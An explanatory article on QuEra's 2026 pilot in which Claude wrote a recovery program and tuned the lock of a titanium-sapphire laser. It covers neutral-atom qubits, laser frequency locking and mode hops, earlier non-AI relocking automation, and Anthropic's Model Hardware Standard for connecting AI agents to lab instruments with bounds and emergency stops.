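# QuEra's use of Claude to automate laser tuning, and what it means for deploying quantum computers

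## Neutral-atom quantum computers, their lasers, and the August 2026 announcement

A neutral-atom quantum computer stores information in qubits that are single uncharged atoms, held and controlled by laser light. QuEra Computing, a Boston company that builds these machines, reported on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic's language model, Claude, had written and validated a program that returns a critical laser to its working frequency within seconds of a fault. Claude had also adjusted the laser to reduce the noise in its light. QuEra expects this to speed up commercial deployments because its lasers have so far depended on a few specialists, whom customers do not have on site.

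### Qubits made of single atoms

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition of both, which physicists write as c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩. The coefficients c₀ and c₁ are complex numbers. Their squared magnitudes, |c₀|² and |c₁|², are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, so they add up to 1. A register of N qubits can be in a superposition of all 2ᴺ strings of N zeros and ones, about 10⁷⁷ strings for 256 qubits.

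However, a measurement returns only one of the strings, and a quantum algorithm helps only if it makes the possibilities interfere so that a useful answer becomes likely (Saffman, 2026, *Neutral atom quantum computing*). The machine also needs entanglement, a joint state of several qubits that can't be described by listing the state of each one. Ordinary waves can imitate a quantum computer without using entanglement, but the energy, space or time they need grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

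QuEra uses rubidium-87 atoms. Two of the atom's lowest energy states, separated by a gap equivalent to 6.8 GHz, can serve as 0 and 1. All rubidium-87 atoms are identical, whereas the superconducting circuits in some rival machines vary in manufacture. A superposition of the two states lasts several seconds, according to another review, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), while a typical operation takes microseconds.

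### What the lasers do

An atom absorbs light strongly only when the light's frequency matches a gap between two of its energy states. Each job in the machine needs its own wavelength because it either uses a different gap or deliberately avoids all of them. *Aquila* (Wurtz, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes each of the six wavelengths used in Aquila, QuEra's first commercial machine. The table gives typical values for rubidium. Most come from Saffman's review. The trapping and rotation wavelengths come from *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a processor in Beijing that a language model calibrates and controls.

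| Job | Typical wavelength | Effect on the atom |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 780 nm | Slows the atom to a few millionths of a degree above absolute zero |
| Trapping and moving | 852 nm | Holds the atom at the focus of the beam |
| Preparing and rotating the qubit | 795 nm | Puts the atom in a known state, or drives it between 0 and 1 |
| Entangling | 420 nm and 1013 nm together | Lifts the outer electron to a very distant orbit |

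Trapping uses light whose frequency is far from any of the atom's energy gaps. Such light rarely excites the atom but still shifts its energy. If the light's frequency is below the gap's, the atom's energy is lowest where the beam is brightest, so a tightly focused beam, called an optical tweezer, holds the atom at its focus. The trap's depth is proportional to I/|Δ|, where I is the light's intensity and Δ is the difference between its frequency and the gap's. The rate at which the atom scatters photons is proportional to I/Δ², so doubling both I and Δ keeps the trap equally deep but halves the scattering. Designers therefore choose a frequency far from the gap's, typically 10 to 100 THz away according to Saffman.

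To arrange the atoms, Aquila first shapes one laser beam into about 600 tweezers, each with about a 60% chance of catching an atom. A camera detects which sites are filled, and a second, steerable set of tweezers moves atoms into the gaps until more than 99% of the chosen sites are full.

Entangling two atoms a few micrometres apart requires a stronger interaction than they normally have. The 420 nm and 1013 nm lasers supply it by lifting an atom's outer electron into a Rydberg state, a highly excited orbit far from the nucleus. A single ultraviolet laser near 300 nm could do the same, but such light is hard to generate. Two atoms both in Rydberg states shift each other's energy by an amount that falls with the sixth power of the distance between them. Wurtz and colleagues put the shift at 1,320 radians per microsecond for atoms 4 micrometres apart and 0.32 for atoms 16 micrometres apart,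 while Aquila's lasers drive the atoms at no more than 15.8 radians per microsecond. For close neighbours, the shift is so large that once one atom is in a Rydberg state, the lasers no longer match the energy needed to excite the other, an effect called the Rydberg blockade. If the lasers illuminate both atoms equally, the pair can end up in a superposition of "first atom excited" and "second atom excited", which is an entangled state.

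Readout also uses light. At the end of a run on Aquila, the tweezers turn back on after being off during the calculation. They hold the atoms that are in the ground state and push away those in the Rydberg state. A camera then records which sites still glow.

Some of these lasers need much more exact frequencies than others. In the laboratory machine of *A compact setup for 87Rb optical tweezer arrays* (2026), the 780 nm cooling laser has a lock, which uses feedback to hold it at one frequency, while the 852 nm trapping laser runs without one. The lasers that drive the qubits have the strictest requirements. Wurtz and colleagues give a tolerance of about 10 kHz, roughly one part in a hundred billion, and list leftover laser noise among Aquila's main sources of error.

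*Holding the Light* (2026), QuEra's technical account of the pilot, describes the laser that Claude worked on as an infrared titanium-sapphire laser. QuEra has not disclosed its wavelength. A 256-atom machine at Harvard, described in *Quantum Phases of Matter on a 256-Atom Programmable Quantum Simulator* (2020), uses an 840 nm titanium-sapphire laser and a crystal that doubles the light's frequency to produce the 420 nm Rydberg light. QuEra's laser may well have a similar role, but that is a guess based on the type of laser.

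### Physical and logical qubits

Two-qubit operations on QuEra's current gate-model machine have a fidelity of 99.2%, according to QuEra's *Gemini-Class Gate-Model Quantum Computer*. That is roughly one error in 125 operations, so a calculation with a million of them would have about 8,000 errors. Better hardware alone is unlikely to reduce errors enough for calculations of that length, and most plans for large machines rely on error correction.

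Error correction entangles many physical qubits, here individual atoms, so that together they hold the information of one logical qubit. The quantum computer repeatedly moves extra atoms next to small groups of these atoms to check a shared property of each group, such as whether an even or odd number of four atoms is in state 1. These checks show where an error has probably occurred without measuring the stored information, which would destroy it. A conventional computer then uses the results to work out the most likely correction.

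How well this works depends on the error rate of the physical qubits, p. There is a threshold, p_th, and in the simplest theory the logical error rate is proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where d, the distance of the code, is the smallest number of single-atom errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. Below the threshold, a larger code means fewer errors. Above it, adding atoms makes matters worse. Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, tested this at Harvard and MIT with up to 448 rubidium atoms, and found that a code of distance 5 made 2.14 times fewer errors per round than one of distance 3. The exponent is 3 for the larger code and 2 for the smaller, so the improvement equals p_th/p, and the physical error rate must have been a little under half the threshold. An error rate of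 0.62% per round remained.

The formula also shows why laser quality matters more as codes grow. At distance 5, the logical error rate rises with the cube of the physical error rate, so noise that raises the physical rate by 10% raises the logical rate by about 33%. Error correction works best when errors affect a few scattered atoms, but a laser that leaves its frequency altogether can affect many atoms at once. In Bluvstein and colleagues' machine, for example, all the atoms of a logical qubit receive the same optical instruction in parallel. Today's machines run short jobs, so a laser fault mostly delays the queue. QuEra warns that in a logical calculation lasting hours or days, the same fault can corrupt the result beyond what error correction can repair.

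### QuEra's machines

Aquila has 256 qubits and has been available since 2022 on Amazon Braket, the quantum computing service of Amazon's cloud company, AWS. It is an analog machine. According to AWS's *QuEra* product page, customers choose where the atoms sit and how the laser drive changes over time, and the atoms then evolve together under that drive. Aquila does not run a sequence of separate logic operations, and it has no error correction.

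The Gemini-class machines do run such sequences. Each has 260 physical qubits and shuttles them between a storage zone and a zone for entangling operations. They are also the machines that QuEra installs at customers' sites. QuEra delivered its first computer outside its own laboratories to AIST, a Japanese national research institute, in Tsukuba, where it stands beside the ABCI-Q supercomputer (QuEra, 2025). AIST's *ABCI-Q Quantum-Classical Hybrid Computing Infrastructure* gave early 2026 as the machine's availability date.

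Libra does not exist yet. In June 2026, QuEra announced that it is planned for 2028, with more than 256 logical qubits and a logical error rate of one in a million (QuEra, 2026).

### The announcement of 27 August 2026

QuEra (2026) published a press release and an accompanying piece for technical readers, *Holding the Light*, on the day that Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification through which AI agents operate physical devices. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Anthropic had begun MHS with Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia, and used QuEra's work as one of its early examples. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reported the release for Fortune and listed QuEra among the partners, along with the biotechnology company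 Genentech and the robot maker Universal Robots.

The press release makes stronger claims in its summary than in its body, and the body's more detailed account is more reliable. The summary places the work on "the laser system in a QuEra quantum computer", but the pilot ran on a testbed, a separate laser setup at QuEra, and the company describes live machines as the next step. The summary also credits the program with holding the laser "steadier than a specialist's manual tune". According to the body, the agent's settings matched the specialist's and corrected one flaw the specialist had left. Those settings came from the agent's tuning, which was separate from the recovery program.

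Sergio Cantu, QuEra's vice president of quantum systems, described a more ambitious goal: "We're building quantum computers that fix themselves." The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* pointed out that the pilot covered one subsystem and that QuEra gave no test results for any other.

### Recovery, tuning and commissioning

Much of the coverage ran together three jobs that differ in when they arise, how long they take by hand and what Claude contributed.

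Recovery means bringing a laser back to its target frequency after the lock has failed. This takes an expert five to ten minutes, and the machine is idle until it is done. Claude wrote a fixed, inspectable program called the recovery controller to do it, which succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. The program runs without a language model.

Tuning improves a lock that already works. A specialist spends 15 to 30 minutes adjusting the feedback's twelve settings, which affect one another, to reduce the remaining noise. In the pilot, Claude searched for better settings on the laser itself, and QuEra's tuning workflow still includes Claude.

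Commissioning means finding working settings for a laser at a new wavelength. QuEra says this takes weeks of hands-on work. The agent did it at a second wavelength in one night, unattended.

OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* introduced the story as being about keeping lasers "precisely tuned" and then credited Claude itself with the 695 recoveries, which the program performed. InternetUA's Ukrainian headline, *ШІ налаштовує лазери квантового комп’ютера в десятки разів швидше за людину* (2026), says that AI tunes the lasers tens of times faster than a human. The speed comparison applies to recovery; for tuning, QuEra measured lower noise. Dexter's Russian-language *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* (2026) extended the claim to tuning a whole quantum computer.

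QuEra's argument for faster deployment applies to all three jobs. Each generation of its machines has more lasers than the last, and more of those machines will be at customers' sites, far from the engineers who know the lasers best. If every laser still needs those engineers' time, their availability will limit how many machines QuEra can install and support.

QuEra automated recovery from common laser faults years ago and reports uptime above 99% for Aquila, so the new controller matters mainly for rarer, more severe faults. Lasers are also not the only reason to keep an expert on site. In a job advertisement for Tsukuba, *Quantum Scientist, Quantum Computing Services*, QuEra sought someone to take charge of the machine's day-to-day operation and to develop its performance, stability and programmability. Automatic laser recovery would cover only part of that job.

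## How a laser is locked to one frequency, and how the lock fails

A titanium-sapphire laser can produce light over a wide range of wavelengths. Elements inside the laser narrow this range to one frequency, and a feedback loop then holds the laser there. If a disturbance is too large for the loop to correct, the laser can settle at another frequency that looks just as stable, which makes recovery difficult.

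### How the laser selects a frequency

The laser takes its name from its crystal, sapphire with a little titanium in it. A separate green laser supplies the crystal with energy, which lets it amplify light of any wavelength from about 670 to 990 nm. Mirrors send the light around a closed ring, through the crystal on every lap. *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors* (2020), a thesis that describes the commercial SolsTiS model, explains that an optical isolator keeps the light travelling in one direction. Beams travelling in both directions would form a standing wave, which would use the crystal's energy in some places and leave it in others, where light of a second frequency could use it.

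Light reinforces itself only if a whole number of wavelengths fits into one lap. For a ring of length L, the allowed frequencies, or modes, are

ν = qc/L

where q is a whole number and c is the speed of light. Neighbouring modes are therefore c/L apart. A French thesis, *Etude du couplage optomecanique dans une cavite de grande finesse*, describes a titanium-sapphire laser with a 1.6 m ring, whose modes are 187 MHz apart. At that spacing, about 770,000 modes fit between 670 and 990 nm.

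The birefringent filter makes the coarsest selection of wavelength. It changes the light's polarization by an amount that depends on the wavelength, and only light that keeps its original polarization gets around the ring with little loss. Turning the filter changes which wavelengths keep their polarization.

The etalon selects more finely. It has two parallel, partly reflecting surfaces, either the faces of a glass plate or the sides of an air gap. Light bouncing between them reinforces itself at frequencies c/(2nd) apart, where d is the distance between the surfaces and n is the refractive index of the material between them, about 1.45 for glass and 1 for air. Tilting the etalon or changing its thickness shifts these transmission peaks. The mode with the lowest loss uses up the crystal's energy until no other mode can grow, so the laser runs at a single frequency.

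*Quantum correlations by four-wave-mixing in atomic vapor. Theory and Experiments* (2011) describes another laser, in which turning the birefringent filter changes the frequency in jumps of 225 GHz. Its etalon is a glass plate 0.5 mm thick, for which the formula gives a peak spacing of about 207 GHz. The two numbers are close, so each jump probably moves the laser from one etalon peak to the next.

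The last element is a piezo, a ceramic that changes length when the voltage across it changes. It moves one of the ring's mirrors, which changes the ring's length and shifts the modes themselves. At a wavelength of 840 nm, lengthening the 1.6 m ring by 840 nm shifts the frequency by one full mode spacing, 187 MHz. A 1 kHz shift requires a length change of only 4.5 picometres, a few hundredths of the width of an atom.

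QuEra uses ±1 kHz to illustrate how exactly its lasers must hold their frequency. This is ten times stricter than the 10 kHz tolerance for Aquila, though the company labels the number as illustrative. Because λ = c/ν, a small change in frequency Δν changes the wavelength by

Δλ = λ²Δν/c

The titanium-sapphire laser in Harvard's 256-atom machine has a wavelength of 840 nm, at which 1 kHz corresponds to 0.0000000024 nm. QuEra's figure of about 0.000000001 nm is the right order of magnitude. The table applies the same conversion to the French laser, which has two etalons.

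| Element | Size | Spacing in frequency | Spacing in wavelength at 840 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin etalon | Under 1 mm if made of glass | 150 GHz | 0.35 nm |
| Thick etalon | 8 mm | 19 GHz | 0.045 nm |
| Ring | 1.6 m | 187 MHz | 0.00044 nm |

### The feedback loop

A titanium-sapphire laser cannot hold its frequency to within a kilohertz on its own. Changes in temperature and air pressure alter the optical length of the laser's ring, and vibration moves its mirrors. A lock therefore continuously compares the laser's frequency with something more stable, usually a reference cavity made of two mirrors a fixed distance apart, often in a vacuum. The cavity transmits light only near its resonant frequencies, which are spaced c/(2L) apart, where c is the speed of light and L is the distance between the mirrors. For mirrors 10 cm apart, the spacing is 1.5 GHz.

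When the laser drifts off a resonance, less light gets through the cavity, but the transmission falls the same way on both sides of the resonance, so the drop doesn't show whether the frequency is too high or too low. The Pound-Drever-Hall method solves this by using the light the cavity reflects. Mäusezahl, Munkes and Löw (2024) call it probably the most widely adopted of the techniques in their *Tutorial on laser locking techniques and the manufacturing of vapor cells*.

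A modulator first adds two weak sidebands to the laser light, one above the main frequency and one below. In the titanium-sapphire laser of *A tunable low-drift laser stabilized to an atomic reference* (2016), they are 91 MHz away. The sidebands are too far from the resonance to enter the cavity, so they reflect almost unchanged. The main beam partly enters, and its reflection returns with a phase shift whose sign depends on which side of the resonance the laser is on. On a photodetector, the reflected beam and the sidebands together produce a signal that oscillates at 91 MHz. Electronics multiply this signal by the original modulation and filter out the fast oscillation. What remains is the error signal, which near the resonance is approximately

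e = K(ν − ν₀)

Here ν₀ is the resonance frequency and K is a constant that depends on the cavity and the electronics. The error signal is zero at resonance and has opposite signs above and below it.

A controller, or servo, turns the error signal into voltages that push the frequency back. If the loop multiplies an error by a gain G, it reduces a slow disturbance by a factor of 1 + G, so cutting a 1 MHz drift to 1 kHz takes a gain of about 1,000. The gain can't be that high for fast disturbances, because every part of the loop adds delay. If a disturbance is fast enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error, so badly chosen settings can make the loop amplify noise.

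A single piezo can't correct everything. The 2016 laser uses a small mirror on a fast piezo to correct small, rapid changes. Three large piezo rings move their mirrors much farther to correct slower changes, at rates up to a few hundred hertz. QuEra describes a similar arrangement in its own laser, where the birefringent filter and the etalon cover the wide ranges and a piezo makes the final adjustment.

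The etalon often has its own feedback loop. In the French laser, the electronics vary the thick etalon's resonance slightly and measure the output power. If the etalon's peak is not centred on the laser's mode, the power varies in step with the resonance, by an amount proportional to the mismatch. The loop corrects the etalon until this variation disappears, which normally prevents the laser from jumping to another mode.

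A locked laser can have a very narrow spread of frequencies and still drift, because its reference cavity drifts. A cavity is a relative reference that needs calibration, unlike an atomic transition, which is absolute (Mäusezahl and colleagues). *A simple digital system for tuning and long-term frequency stabilisation* (Beterov, Markovski and colleagues, 2014) describes a titanium-sapphire laser used to excite rubidium atoms to Rydberg states. Locking narrowed the laser's spread of frequencies to less than 10 kHz, but its frequency drifted by more than 30 MHz an hour even with the cavity at a controlled temperature. At that rate, the laser would cross the width of the atomic resonance, about 5 MHz, in ten minutes. The team corrected the drift by comparing the laser, through a second cavity, with a diode laser locked to rubidium vapour.

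### Mode hops and wrong-mode locks

The Pound-Drever-Hall error signal corrects the laser toward the resonance only while the laser's frequency error is smaller than the frequency gap between the main beam and either sideband. For the 2016 laser, this capture range is ±91 MHz. Outside it, the servo can't return the laser to the resonance, and the lock fails.

A failed lock is easy to restore if the laser is still in the same mode, for example after somebody briefly blocks the beam. A large disturbance can also cause a mode hop. In the French laser, for example, a knock can shift the thick etalon. The laser stays in its original mode as long as that mode is closest to the etalon's peak and so has the lowest loss. Once the peak has moved more than halfway to the next mode, that mode has the lowest loss, and the laser jumps to it, 187 MHz away. Similarly, a shift of the thin etalon can make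 the laser jump to another peak of the thick one, 19 GHz away, and a shift of the birefringent filter can cause a jump of 150 GHz. The 19 GHz jump is about 200 times larger than a capture range of 91 MHz.

Returning the disturbed element to its old setting may not return the laser to its old frequency, an effect known as hysteresis. QuEra compares the frequency to a ball on a see-saw with several dips in it. Levelling the see-saw leaves the ball in whichever dip it has rolled into. In a laser with an etalon servo, this can happen because the servo centres the etalon on whatever mode the laser is in. After a hop, the servo holds the laser in the new mode as firmly as it held it in the old one. Because the etalon has moved, the other elements' old settings no longer produce the old frequency.

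Piezos make this worse because their length depends on earlier voltages as well as the present one. Beterov and colleagues found that this hysteresis and other nonlinear behaviour shifted the peaks in their scanning cavity slightly from scan to scan. Recording the voltages of a good lock and restoring them later therefore does not reliably recover it.

After a hop, the piezo may bring the laser onto a resonance of the reference cavity near its new frequency, and the servo will lock to it. This is called a wrong-mode lock. All the cavity's resonances have nearly the same shape, so the error signal stays close to zero, the transmission is high and the laser's linewidth is as narrow as before. The lock's own measurements therefore can't distinguish this from a correct lock. But the light is now at least one resonance away from the correct frequency, which is more than a gigahertz for a typical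 10 cm cavity, and it no longer has the intended effect on the atoms.

A wavemeter, which measures the laser's absolute wavelength, can reveal the error, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. Beterov and colleagues used one that can be wrong by 200 MHz, which is 200,000 times QuEra's illustrative tolerance. Their reference cavity has resonances 750 MHz apart, so the wavemeter can still identify the right one, and the cavity then provides the precision. The same wavemeter would not be good enough for a longer cavity with resonances less than about 400 MHz apart, because the readings for two neighbours could overlap.

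A wider capture range makes relocking easier but can also create more ways to lock at the wrong frequency. King, Leopold and colleagues (2018), in *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions*, stabilized a diode laser by sending some of its light back into it from a cavity. Stronger feedback widened the capture range from 210 to 800 MHz, but it also let the laser run stably at two other frequencies, each 22 GHz from the right one, so they chose the weaker feedback.

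### Recovering the lock by hand

QuEra outlines how a specialist recovers a titanium-sapphire laser after a mode hop. The central step is to move the coarse element further than the target seems to require, past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode, and then to ease it back quickly so that the laser settles in the right one. Combined with the usual steps for locking a laser to a cavity, the full sequence looks roughly like this:

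1. Read the wavemeter and the cavity transmission. If the wavelength is right and only the lock has dropped, go straight to step 4.
2. Switch off the servo, so that it doesn't hold the laser in the wrong mode. Sweep the birefringent filter past the threshold and ease it back until the wavelength is close to the target.
3. Adjust the etalon to remove the remaining error, checking the wavemeter after each change.
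4. Scan the piezo back and forth until the cavity transmission shows a peak.
5. Stop the scan at the peak, switch the servo on, and adjust it until the transmission is highest.
6. Read the wavemeter again. If the laser has locked to the wrong resonance, release it and repeat the search.

The order matters because moving a coarse element changes the frequency by far more than the finer ones can correct. Steps 2 and 3 require the most skill because no dial shows the threshold for leaving a mode, and the laser can hop again while the specialist is adjusting it.

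### What ordinary automation had already achieved

Laboratories were automating much of this work long before language models could operate instruments. Some of the best evidence comes from optical lattice clocks, which keep time by the frequency of light that excites trapped atoms. Like neutral-atom quantum computers, these clocks need several lasers at exact frequencies, and a clock can stop if one laser loses its lock.

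*A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* (Hill, Hobson and colleagues, 2016) reports a 25-day run of a strontium clock at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A program used a wavemeter to recover some of the clock's diode lasers automatically. If one of the two lasers that return stray atoms to the cooling cycle hopped to another mode, the program ramped that laser's piezo, monitored the frequency, and changed the current until the piezo could reach the right wavelength again. The clock produced good data 84% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the last 16 days, when the routines were running, which implies about 65% for the first nine days. The routines may not account for all of the improvement.

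The clock also had a titanium-sapphire laser, a SolsTiS, to trap its atoms, but the wavemeter routines Hill and colleagues describe are for the diode lasers. In *Optical to microwave clock frequency ratios* (2016), Lodewyck, Bilicki and colleagues at the Paris Observatory describe fitting every laser system of their strontium clocks with a microcontroller that could detect and correct most common failures. The trapping laser in their measurements was also a SolsTiS. The Paris clock ran unattended at night and needed limited manual tuning by day. The clock and the equipment that compared it with other clocks had a combined uptime of 93% over ten days in 2014 and 83% over three weeks in 2015.

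This is the strongest evidence that a titanium-sapphire laser does not need AI to recover from everyday faults, though people still had to step in during the day. *Demonstration of the nearly continuous operation of an 171Yb optical lattice clock* (2020) reports that an ytterbium clock with its own relocking scheme later ran for 80.3% of half a year. Clocks also stop for reasons unrelated to lasers, so none of these percentages measures relocking alone.

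Simpler lasers can relock in seconds. *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* (Jiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated fibre laser at China's National Time Service Centre. When the lock fails, the controller scans the piezo around its last good voltage, first over 10 volts, then 20, then 30 and so on. It keeps the servo on during the search, so it doesn't need a separate step to close the loop. When enough light comes through the cavity, the controller stops the scan and makes a fine adjustment. The team interrupted the light 157 times, and the median time to relock was 16.6 seconds. A digital controller from 2016 took eight minutes with a different laser.

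A group with some of the same members later reported a much faster version in a case that fits a standard equipment rack. *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median relocking time of about 1.14 seconds over roughly 100 trials, with about 98% of attempts taking less than 1.5 seconds. The laser's controller waits about half a second before it reacts to a drop in transmission, because a brief vibration can otherwise trigger an unnecessary search. In January 2026, *A Vehicle-portable Ultra-stable Laser for Operating on Highways* had already reported relocking in under a second, so speed alone was not new when QuEra announced its results that August.

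### Why titanium-sapphire lasers are harder

These fast routines scan one actuator until light appears and then engage the lock. This suits a fibre laser that stays close to its old frequency when the lock drops, because the controller needs to search only a small range and can usually treat a bright signal as success. The 2022 laser locks only when transmission is at least 70% of normal, which excludes resonances with a different beam shape. A threshold like this would not exclude the next resonance with the same beam shape, which can be just as bright.

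Such routines also work well when their designers know which faults to expect. The vehicle-mounted laser responds differently to two causes of failure. After a shock, it searches for the resonance with an optimization algorithm. When slow drift is about to break the lock, it corrects the piezo voltage.

A titanium-sapphire laser can fail in many more ways. In the French laser, about 100 ring modes fit between two peaks of the thick etalon, and about eight of those peaks fit between two peaks of the thin one. That makes roughly 800 modes, not counting the effect of the birefringent filter. The recovery program must identify which element has moved and correct it without disturbing the others, and hysteresis makes stored settings unreliable. Because a piezo scan can find a bright resonance in many of the modes, the program also needs an absolute wavelength reading before it can report success.

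Mode hops remain hard to handle automatically in other systems, too. *Rapid and robust laser-frequency auto-locking using Bayesian-optimization and discrete-wavelet-transformation algorithms* (2026) describes a method that chooses each new search point from the results so far. It finds a distant reference signal five times as efficiently as a step-by-step scan and identifies it correctly 99.5% of the time, but automatic diagnosis of mode hops is left to future work. The ion experiment in *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) automatically checks for the correct cavity mode by varying a laser's control voltage slightly, and starts relocking if the frequency reading becomes unstable. If the master laser at 729 nm fails, the system relocks it and then the lasers that depend on it, in sequence. A person still watches one laser, at 212 nm, and corrects it by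 hand when necessary.

QuEra had written a conventional program for titanium-sapphire lasers, but it could recover only from the failures that its engineers had thought to list.

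## How the Model Hardware Standard lets an AI agent operate instruments

To handle failures its engineers had not listed, QuEra needed a system that could experiment on the laser and learn from the results. A language model can propose experiments, but on its own it only produces text. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) turns that text into commands for instruments and limits what the commands can do.

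### A different interface for every instrument

Instruments from different manufacturers rarely work together without custom software. Each has its own programming interface, the set of commands other software uses to control it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) notes that one machine may support only Python code while another uses Java. Data formats also differ, which leaves results stuck in each manufacturer's own system, according to FHI's *lads brengt orde in het digitale laboratorium*, a Dutch report on a 2026 laboratory automation conference.

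Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, quotes Arco Bast, a scientist at Janelia, on the work this causes. Even connecting a camera to a microscope's stage used to take custom software, and a complicated experiment could take weeks to connect. If every pair of n devices needs its own connection, the total is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 21 connections for seven devices. With a shared standard, each device connects once, so seven are enough. Few experiments need every possible pair, but the work still grows quickly as a laboratory adds equipment.

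A programming interface also leaves out much of what a person must know to use a device safely. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which affects how fast the arm can safely move but may not appear in its code. Such facts are often in a paper manual, on one user's computer or only in the memory of experienced staff. For a titanium-sapphire laser, they include how far to push the birefringent filter before the laser leaves the wrong mode.

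### The driver and device discovery

A driver is software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver offers two basic commands, "read" and "write", which could be used to get or set a temperature, for example. The driver converts them into the commands the device's own interface requires, so the agent doesn't have to learn that interface.

Somebody still has to write the driver, although an agent can help. The device must also have a programming interface, though this requirement may not be strict. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' reports by the IT company noze, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a plate reader that could be operated only through its on-screen controls.

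The idea started with Bast, who built a shared table in computer memory that holds the current state of all the devices in an experiment. Any connected program can read the table. A new camera therefore needs to connect only to the table, and the other programs can stay as they are. Anthropic and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which runs Janelia, developed this into a general standard.

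Drivers also let an agent search the network for equipment and learn what each device can do. For example, a protocol can specify a spin at 15,000 rpm without naming a centrifuge, and software from Tetsuwan Scientific, an MHS partner, then looks for a suitable one.

SiLA, a laboratory standard whose current version dates from 2018, already supports discovery, according to the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening (SLAS). LADS, another standard for laboratory devices, offers "plug and play" connections between equipment from different manufacturers, as described in the OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA*. noze argues that MHS differs mainly in its device descriptions, which are written for a language model to read and include physical constraints and safety limits.

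### Tags and the reference file

These descriptions start as tags, which are short notes in ordinary language that the user attaches to the driver. Users can write the tags themselves or let an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver then generates a reference file from the tags. The file lists what the device can measure, which settings the agent can change and which safety limits apply.

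QuEra has not published its reference file. The table shows what a file for a titanium-sapphire laser might contain, based on how such lasers work.

| Item | Commands | Note for the agent | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavemeter | Read | Shows the absolute wavelength; check it after every lock | None |
| Cavity transmission | Read | High at every resonance, so a high value does not prove the wavelength is right | None |
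| Birefringent filter | Read, write | Changes the frequency in large jumps | Range of travel |
| Piezo voltage | Read, write | The same voltage may not give the same frequency twice | Minimum and maximum voltage |
| Servo | Read, write | Switch off before moving the filter | On or off only |

The agent needs the notes as much as the commands because without the second note, for example, it could mistake a wrong-mode lock for success. But a reference file contains only what somebody thought to write down. The interview may help by prompting users for facts they take for granted, though Anthropic has not reported how often it misses something important.

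### Three ways to send commands

An agent can operate an MHS device through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a command line or code files.

MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect language models to software and data. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic compared it to USB in an interview with Forlini. With MCP, the model writes a structured request, such as one to read the wavemeter, and the software returns the result. On a command line, the agent types the equivalent instruction as text. A code file is a program that can combine many commands, include calculations and decisions, and control several devices.

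Forlini describes MHS as built on MCP, but the other two routes work without MCP or AI. Techzine's *New Anthropic standard MHS connects AI to machines* notes that people can control the same devices directly from the command line or from code. A laboratory could therefore connect its equipment through MHS without using a language model. MHS also works with other companies' models, so a laboratory that does use a language model isn't tied to Claude.

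### Why the agent writes scripts

An agent that sends commands one at a time has to read each result and work out what to do next. If this takes three seconds per step, scanning a piezo through 1,000 voltages would take 50 minutes, while a program that needs one millisecond per step would finish in a second. The slow scan might also fail because the laser can drift while it runs. The laser that Beterov and colleagues used drifted by more than 30 MHz an hour, so the resonance would have moved by over 25 MHz before the scan ended.

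*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists slow responses among the reasons many researchers thought language models unsuitable for full control of robots, and argues that such limitations are starting to disappear. Faster models will be able to do more steps themselves, but some jobs will remain too fast for them for a long time. For example, a laser servo that corrects disturbances at 300 Hz has about three milliseconds per cycle. It makes sense for electronics to run the feedback, a script to run the recovery, and the agent to improve the script.

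Anthropic observed Claude making this kind of transition while aligning a laser beam, which meant adjusting the beam's direction, not its frequency. Claude made an adjustment, checked a camera image to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the beam with a single command and no further reasoning by the model.

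Anthropic has not published the script, but the calculation can be simple. Suppose one step of control A moves the spot on the camera 4 pixels right and 1 up, and one step of control B moves it 1 pixel left and 3 up. If the spot needs to move 18 pixels right and 11 up, the numbers of steps, a and b, must satisfy

4a − b = 18
a + 3b = 11

The solution is a = 5 and b = 2. The script makes these adjustments, takes another picture and repeats the calculation if the spot is still off target, because real mounts don't move by exactly the same amount every time. Claude's trial adjustments would provide the four numbers on the left-hand side, and the script can then calculate each correction from a picture alone.

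A script is also cheaper to run than a model, as SiliconANGLE points out, and engineers can read it before they use it. A deterministic script always sends the same commands for the same readings, so they can test it and expect the results to apply later. QuEra's recovery controller is one such script. But a script handles only the situations its code covers. If somebody replaces a mirror mount, for example, the four numbers may be wrong, and the agent or an engineer has to measure them again.

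### Limits outside the model

An MHS driver can specify bounds, interlocks and emergency stops. A bound is the lowest or highest value a setting can take. A laboratory might cap the strength of a microscope's laser because too much light damages some samples. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limits on a robot arm's speed and angles. An interlock prevents a device from running unless a condition is met, such as its safety cover being closed. An emergency stop halts the device immediately.

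Interlocks and emergency stops are much older than MHS, and many are electrical. Agilent's *BenchCel Microplate Handler User Guide* describes a robot that moves sample plates and can operate only while its safety circuit is closed. Pressing the red emergency button breaks this circuit and disables the motors, according to Agilent's *Emergency stops*. Such a stop should work even if the controlling computer has crashed. The robot isn't safe immediately, though, so Agilent tells users to keep clear until it stops moving.

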